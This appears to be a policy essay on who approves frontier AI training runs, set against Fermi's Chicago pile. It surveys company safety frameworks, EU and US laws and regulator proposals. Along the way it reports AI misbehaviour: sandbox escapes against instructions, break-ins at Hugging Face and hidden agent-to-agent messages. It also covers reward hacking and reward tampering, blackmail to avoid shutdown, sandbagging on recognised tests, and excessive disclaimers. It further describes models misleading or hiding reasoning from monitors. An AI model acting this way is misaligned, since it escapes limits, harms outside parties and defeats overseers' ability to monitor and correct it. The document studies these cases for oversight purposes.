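In a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end the risks from public or internal use by stopping that use. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the company never trains or uses the model again. Saving checkpoints lets developers undo a bad stretch of training, but each checkpoint is another copy to protect from theft.

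Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company decided its Claude Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Much of this work came after the model existed. A developer that wanted to protect a new model from the start would have to finish such work before the training run.

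### Use inside the company

A company usually uses a new model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's rules asked for a public post, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. The method was harmless, but closing the post would have been just as useless if it had contained a password or instructions for a weapon.

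OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole work sessions, and then restored limited access. This was reasonable, and the limited access probably kept the damage small, but each new test was based on a failure that had already happened.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down, and it expected this to change within months. The four companies could redact information and could have withdrawn without anyone knowing, so the findings may be somewhat too favourable to them. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another two months after the assessment period ended.

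Employees are also a risk. METR points out in its 2025 essay that they could use an unreleased model for their own purposes, and that tests just before release would come too late to prevent this.

### Flaws that surface later

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which is not always what the developer wanted. A model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. This is called reward hacking, and it can affect how the model behaves in other situations.

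Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own real training environments where a model had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less in the same hacking simulations.

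The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training, because all 80 of its environments were open to cheating. When Anthropic reviewed the environments it was actually using in April, it flagged just over 10 per cent, and some of those had other faults. Another model simulated the computers under attack, so the experiment does not show how often such attacks would succeed.

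Reward hacking may not explain every case. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed in one of the real incidents. The behaviour appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on.

A flaw of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. Ordinary behavioural tests showed little sign of a problem in the model trained on the 80 environments. Anthropic's checks before release also did not show that its real models would behave as badly as they did.

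### Would approval at release be enough?

Many people think a government or company should decide whether a model is safe when it is about to be released. METR disagrees, but its essay explains the reasoning fairly. Regulators test cars, toys and medicines before sale because the main danger is to customers, and a model has no customers until people outside the company can use it. Almost every AI bill in the US Congress follows this approach, according to a campaign group's post, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

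Nobody can reliably predict a new model's dangerous abilities before training, but a finished model can be tested, so requiring approval before training might mean deciding with less information. A model on properly isolated machines also cannot attack anyone. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

This is close to right for pretraining, apart from theft. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, because somebody has to make sure the isolation works before the run starts. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and considered it sound, but the agents got out through unknown flaws in a service they needed for installing software. Cutting off every such service would be safer but would rule out some of the tasks developers most want to train on.

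Developers decide whether to release a model after they have begun using it internally. The main thing to approve before a training run may therefore be its security and isolation, which engineers can inspect, rather than a forecast of the model's abilities. A second approval could come before the model gets tools or staff begin to use it.

### Stopping a run

A training run is much easier to stop than a chain reaction. The Chicago pile's power would have kept doubling until someone inserted an absorber, but a paused model is a set of files and does nothing until someone runs it again. The developer can also go back to an earlier version of the model, which Fermi could not have done with an overheated pile.

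In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments. In April it froze all changes to those environments for about a month so that it could repair them.

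After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. After the September escape, OpenAI halted all use of its most capable models and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the first pauses but wanted predictable rules that outsiders could verify instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

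A checkpoint restores only the model. Restarting from the 11 May version would have removed whatever OpenAI's agents learned after that date but would not have taken back Hugging Face's passwords. To prevent harm outside the company, the developer has to stop the model before it acts, so the speed of the warning matters.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new monitoring system. Software watches the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated checkers, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

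Even when this system works as planned, an hour could pass between the first suspicious sign and the pause. The model in the contest took only an hour to escape. A monitor might just have stopped it in time by detecting its first attempts, but detecting only the escape would have been too late.

On 20 September the alert came within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI discovered this fault during a real escape, whereas Fermi's team had learned from a false alarm on the morning of the test that its automatic safety rod worked.

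OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had already used the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so this was an easier test than catching something new.

People can also fail to act on a warning. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know how significant this was. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI employees had known for weeks that a swarm of agents had earlier hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as mistakes. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who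 must respond to a warning and who may stop a run.

### What a checkpoint test can show

Developers learn about a checkpoint mainly by testing it. They test its abilities, such as whether it can break into a practice network, and its conduct, by putting it in situations where it could gain something by misbehaving. They can also read the records of the training run, which show what the model did outside these special tests.

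Developers publish little about how often they test checkpoints. The interval matters because a weekly test could let a bad habit develop for seven days before anyone saw it, and an agent with internet access can do a lot in that time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family in 2025, was the company's first to have a live alignment assessment during training. That assessment helped reveal that the models would sometimes blackmail fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.

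Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a short test. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs, or one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into real systems. At this rate, a set of 1,000 tests would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one such run. The actual chance depends on how closely the tests resemble the situations that provoke the behaviour, and Anthropic had never run a test with these mixed signals and no permitted solution.

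A harder problem is that current models can often tell when they are being tested. According to an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, a model that reasons at length before answering might recognise a known test of dangerous abilities, work out what a high score would lead to and deliberately do badly.

Suppose one checkpoint in ten has a serious flaw, and a test catches 90 per cent of flawed checkpoints with no false alarms. The table gives the chance that a checkpoint that passes the test is still flawed.

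| | After passing one test | After passing two |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint recognises the test | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Half of the flawed ones recognise it and behave well | 5.8% | 5.3% |

A second test removes most of the remaining doubt in the first row but hardly helps in the second, because a checkpoint that detected the first test will probably detect the next one too.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic built a simulation of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if they had believed it was the real internet.

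However, Mythos 5 also repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation during the incident itself, when it was attacking real systems. Anthropic replayed parts of that incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. So a model's statement that it is in a test does not show that it would behave well outside one.

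Fermi's neutron counter measured the quantity that drove the danger, and theory predicted how the count would rise as the pile approached the critical point. A second reading reduced the random error. The counter could malfunction, but nothing in the pile responded to being measured. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

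Training against a monitor can make this worse, since a model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish what a model writes while it is thinking, but discovered in spring 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

### How large could the harm be?

The worst plausible accident with the Chicago pile would have been confined mostly to the stadium and the nearest streets, because the pile held a limited amount of fuel and the reaction would have slowed as the pile heated up. Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit to the harm an AI training run could do.

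The incidents of 2026 were serious but limited. OpenAI's agents obtained passwords and some private data from Hugging Face, and Kahn reports that in other incidents agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. These incidents involved particular models pursuing narrow tasks, so they don't show how much harm a more capable model could do, or how much a person could do with a stolen one.

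Computing power partly limits the harm a model can do, because a model can act only while chips are running it. A developer that kept a model on isolated machines and could switch them off would have something like the pile's physical limit. That limit would disappear if the weights got out, because they are easy to copy and other people own chips. Even a few copies could do great harm if they helped someone make a biological weapon, so we can't work out how many people could die by counting chips.

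Developers' own estimates mostly concern how likely a catastrophe is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It rates this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". That may well have been right for those models, but without an upper limit on the possible harm, it is hard to know whether "very low" is low enough.

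## Who approves frontier training runs now, and on what evidence?

As of December 2026, companies decide for themselves whether to start training a frontier model. The EU, California and New York all have rules for frontier developers, but none requires government permission to train. OpenAI has published the strictest approval procedure for individual runs, which it began introducing in September after its models had escaped. Most of the evidence behind these decisions comes from existing models, since nobody can test a model before training it.

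| Rules | Who decides | Who can object | Duty before training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff and outside reviewers can criticise; the board and a trust must approve in some cases | None in general, but a promise to delay in two situations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company leadership | An internal advisory group; the board | Safeguards during development, but only at the "Critical" level |
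| OpenAI's training guidelines | Senior research and safety leaders | Each of them has a veto, and a colleague writes a dissent | A written safety argument for each frontier reinforcement learning run |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google's internal governance bodies | The same bodies | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The company | The European Commission, through fines and orders | Notify the Commission; under the code, continue only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
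| California's SB 53 | The company | The state attorney general, in court | None for a particular run |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company | The state attorney general, in court | None for a particular run |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to have specified safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pause development as well as release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

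To keep that promise, Anthropic had to know when a model was approaching a dangerous level. The first version therefore called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before training reached that level. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. Anthropic still explains on its policy page that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic, 2026).

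On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment, partly because its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). For example, models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a trial with real laboratory experiments took so long that stronger models were out before it finished. Anthropic also said that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

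The first reason is weaker than it looks, because when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it had applied the stricter safeguards. It took more than uncertainty to make the old policy unworkable: caution was about to become very burdensome, and a company that kept its promise might have had to stop for years.

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and if its pause would not persuade any of them to stop. But every leading developer can believe both things about its own position, and if they all do, none will pause. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important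 decisions.

The change is also hard to reconcile with an earlier joint promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the first sixteen. The signatories agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

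Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July) still commits the company to delaying development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well as they do. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although a pause may matter most then. Anthropic can also pause when the policy doesn't require it, and its pause after the summer's incidents appears to have been voluntary.

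### How Anthropic decides, and what METR found

Anthropic now bases its decisions on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff draft each report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

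None of this has to happen before a particular training run. A Risk Report covers released models and the riskiest internal ones. If Anthropic finds that a model already in internal use is significantly riskier than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three and a half months. At that rate, it would grow 1.8-fold between reports three months apart and 3.3-fold between reports six months apart.

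On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's report, which assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour their developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was low as of July. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

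An argument from limited capability can be good evidence about July's models, but it is poor evidence for approving the next run, because that run is meant to remove the limit. The review also came about three months after the date it covered, and less than three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's capability index.

METR could criticise the decision but not block it. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a highly capable model is involved and the public report omits too much for readers to judge it. Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable, and METR found it plausible that the July models already did. Still, METR saw evidence that the public did not and disagreed openly, which is more than most developers allow.

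### OpenAI's rules for development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

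The Critical level first took effect in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development of its upcoming Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

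This is probably the clearest case of a safety framework slowing development as well as release. Tests of an existing model triggered the slowdown, so the rule could only apply partway through development. The 2025 framework also called for halting further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let work continue if it met the new security requirements, which is consistent with that rule only if those requirements were adequate.

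A second weakness is that the safeguards depended on how capable OpenAI expected a model to be. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning with tools on models above a certain capability. While its largest planned run was on hold, it trained smaller models to study their behaviour, which is much closer to Fermi's approach.

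### A safety argument for each run

On 28 September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have to make.

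卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's procedure in more detail. Before starting or continuing a run, the training team explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, the company must begin pausing every affected run.

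*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) adds that responsibility for the safety argument should count in senior leaders' performance reviews. OpenAI had begun applying the guidelines by then but expected to revise them.

The guidelines cover the part of training where models act, which carries most of the danger apart from theft. Requiring unanimity also favours caution, because a single reviewer with doubts can stop a run. But the reviewers' vetoes are not fully independent, because they all work for the company, read the same document and have reasons to want the model. The dissent report partly makes up for this. It plays a similar role to the devil's advocate Kent wanted for the collider reviews, but Kent also wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part.

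A dissent report only works if employees feel free to write a harsh one. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI abruptly dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The three acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

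The evidence about containment has improved. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline training environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, which OpenAI could then work on blocking.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the safeguards into three stages. Research models stay in sandboxes, models in internal use need alignment tests and close monitoring, and released models need protection against misuse as well. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, and that the system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, this took two and a half hours. The 35 seconds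 do not include the time before a person or program gives the order.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

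OpenAI gave up a product launch because of test results, which is good evidence that its tests can change a decision. But by then OpenAI had already trained the model and taken whatever risks the training involved. No regulator had to approve either the training or the decision to shelve the model.

The delay also did fairly little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models. The system would face a harder test if fixing a flaw took a year and a competitor was about to overtake the developer.

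### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company tests its models regularly and sets alert thresholds below those levels so that it has time to respond. Google's internal governance bodies review a safety case before the public release of a model that has reached a critical level, and also before large-scale internal use if the model has reached the most advanced levels of AI research ability.

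The framework does not require approval before a training run starts. Its first version, in 2024, listed pausing further development as one possible response if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Google also presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if other developers adopt them too. Google had therefore made this argument before Anthropic did in February 2026, but it had never made a promise as firm as the one Anthropic withdrew.

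### What the law requires

Among these laws, only the EU's AI Act creates a duty that can begin around the start of training. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate this total before a large pretraining run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, but does not have to wait for an answer.

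The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they have determined its systemic risks are acceptable, and to run lighter tests at set points during development. This is the closest current rules come to requiring approval for training, but each company sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

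Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand safety measures or order a model off the market. But developers submit their full report on a model only around the time of release, and it is uncertain how far the Act applies to models that a company never sells. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included research models that the company did not plan to release.

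California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report by the time they release a new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The law has no approval step.

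Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Several of the law's incident categories require a death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so some of the 2026 escapes might not have qualified.

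SB 53 requires companies to follow their own published frameworks, so it could turn voluntary promises into legal duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have limited this effect by writing separate compliance frameworks for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach and may go beyond them. This is sensible legal drafting, but it probably lets a company break its more ambitious promises without breaking the law.

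New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing, but not training, a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The RAISE Act now gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

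### Approval by a regulator

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes phasing in government approval of frontier training runs. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, as some rules already required. Later they would also submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected capabilities, the security of its weights and the plans for testing it, and independent assessors could check this assessment. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, and would do so only if satisfied that the risk was low enough. Regulators already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments in advance.

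Enforcement would rely on chips, because only companies that accepted oversight could assemble the huge numbers of advanced chips a frontier run needs. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply would suggest the chip was busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn that the chip was in use but not what for, which would protect trade secrets. Belfield expects the cost to be modest because few companies can do frontier runs and each does only one or two a year.

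That estimate is out of date. In May and June 2026, OpenAI alone began reinforcement learning runs for several research models, and such runs can stop, change and restart many times. A regulator that had to approve every change would either delay the runs or start approving changes without proper review. It would probably work better to approve the containment and monitoring for a whole programme of runs, then inspect it without warning.

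A threshold in computing power also goes out of date. Patel and Han's figures imply that training became about 50 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025. If that happened again over the next six years, a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation runs with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the largest runs, but then a developer might not need approval to train a model as dangerous as one that had needed it a few years earlier. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending so heavily on computing power.

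Under a licensing system, a regulator would approve companies rather than individual training runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed this to the US Senate in May 2023, suggesting an agency that could license powerful AI development and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety rules. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of training a given model to keep falling until there were too many developers to police, and warned that licences would concentrate power in a few companies. The objection about policing is weaker for the largest runs, which remain extremely expensive, but the one about concentration applies fully because the companies best able to afford a licence are already ahead.

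The regulator would have no better forecast of a new model's abilities than the companies have now, whatever form approval took. It would have the advantage of not having a product to sell, but it would have to compete for experts with developers, who can pay far more.

### Can a written argument be trusted?

In a safety case, a developer must set out its claims and the evidence for each, so that critics can see where the argument is weak. This suits a new technology because the developer can choose relevant evidence instead of following rules written for older models. OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

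Safety cases have failed badly even in aviation. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. They had left about 40 per cent of the identified hazards open.

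AI developers have shorter records, but they face a similar temptation to assume that the next model will be as safe as the last one. A reviewer who can demand more evidence and refuse permission gives the team a reason to check more carefully. Outsiders cannot check a safety argument when its most important evidence is confidential. OpenAI's guidelines would give its board committee and auditors access to that evidence, but the public would normally see an account only after a serious incident.

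### A limit on the probability of losing control

In May 2025 the Guardian reported that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had called on AI developers to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a very powerful AI. He argued that it was not enough for a company to feel good about its system, and hoped that agreement among several companies' estimates would create the political will for global safety rules.

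The name refers to Arthur Compton and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, not to the Chicago pile. The Guardian reported that Compton had accepted odds of slightly less than one in three million, but Pearl Buck's original account gives three in a million, which is nine times as high.

Tegmark, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni attempted a calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker language models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for sabotaged code. They gave the models chess-style ratings and fitted curves to the results. With a gap of 400 points, at which the better of two chess players would win about ten times as often as the other, the supervisor succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in the debate and about 9 per cent in the game where it did worst. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race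 to superhuman AI at about 90 per cent.

The experiment is a real attempt to measure something relevant, and the supervisors' poor results are worrying. But turning these results into a probability of catastrophe requires assuming that the games resemble real supervision, that the gap will be about that large, and that failed supervision leads to a loss of control. A company could choose milder assumptions and get a much lower estimate. Any very low estimate would also have to include the chance that the calculation was flawed.

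Nuclear regulators can use numerical limits because engineers have decades of failure records for valves, pumps and power supplies. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year. AI has no comparable records for catastrophes, though counts of smaller incidents are beginning to accumulate. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies use an acceptable level of risk to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

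Asking for the number could still be useful, because a description such as "very low" can hide a disagreement. If a company wrote down 1 in 1,000 before a run and an outside reviewer wrote down 1 in 10, they would know they had a disagreement to settle.

### A shared ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety and people's own capabilities grew. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each limit before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model had reached a limit.

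A limit on pretraining loss has an advantage over rules based on finished models, because developers can forecast loss well from small runs and so could tell before a run whether it was likely to exceed the limit. But reinforcement learning can then make the same model far more capable, which is one of Kaplan's objections to using loss.

The proposal addresses the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise, which was that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Under a shared rule, companies would all stop at the same point. But OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what a developer would have to show to pass it. Until it does, companies can support the idea without accepting any particular restriction. Rivals who agree to slow down together could also be challenged under competition law unless a government approves the arrangement.

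Verification would be even harder, because each company would have to trust the others to report their results honestly, and a secret run would be most valuable just above the limit, where everyone else had stopped. OpenAI has promised to build common standards with other developers "with or without government support", and also backs compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A voluntary agreement could start sooner than a law, but any member could leave it, as Anthropic left its own commitment, and it would not bind developers that never joined.

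## What have people concluded for AI from the pile, and do the arguments hold?

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from the Chicago pile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that AI development should stop until somebody understands AI far better. Others want to go ahead in small, measured steps, as Fermi did. Each reading fits part of the history. Fermi needed his instruments as well as his understanding, and AI developers have no instrument as good as his neutron counter.

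### Understanding or "safety theater"?

Yudkowsky and Soares write on their *If Anyone Builds It* website that the pile had almost none of the safety measures a modern visitor would look for, such as a containment building, inspectors or a thick rulebook, and that high school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked the bricks. They think it did not melt down because Fermi knew the rules of the process before he started, and that inspectors and a handbook would have been little help if nobody had understood the pile.

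Their argument for AI has roughly four premises:

1. Some processes have a threshold beyond which they behave unlike every smaller version that anyone has tested.
2. AI development is probably such a process, and crossing its threshold would be far worse than irradiating Chicago.
3. Only understanding the process in advance keeps people safe at such a threshold.
4. Nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions.

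They conclude that people should work out the science first. Fermi could have been wrong, but they decline to judge him because the test could not have destroyed humanity and the war may have justified the gamble.

The fourth premise is the best supported, since people who build AI concede much of it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's large training runs "are experiments" whose results sometimes surprise it, and that there is no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a model will apply what it has learned to unfamiliar situations. This is good evidence, because a company scientist has little reason to exaggerate his own ignorance.

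The second premise is less certain. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a dialogue in which one speaker sees no reason to stop stacking bricks while scientists disagree about where the danger begins. The other replies that the disagreement shows they don't know what they are doing. That reply is good when a process is known to have a dangerous threshold. With AI, researchers also disagree about whether the feedback between AI and AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. Their disagreement is still a reason for caution, but a weaker one.

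### Is their physics right?

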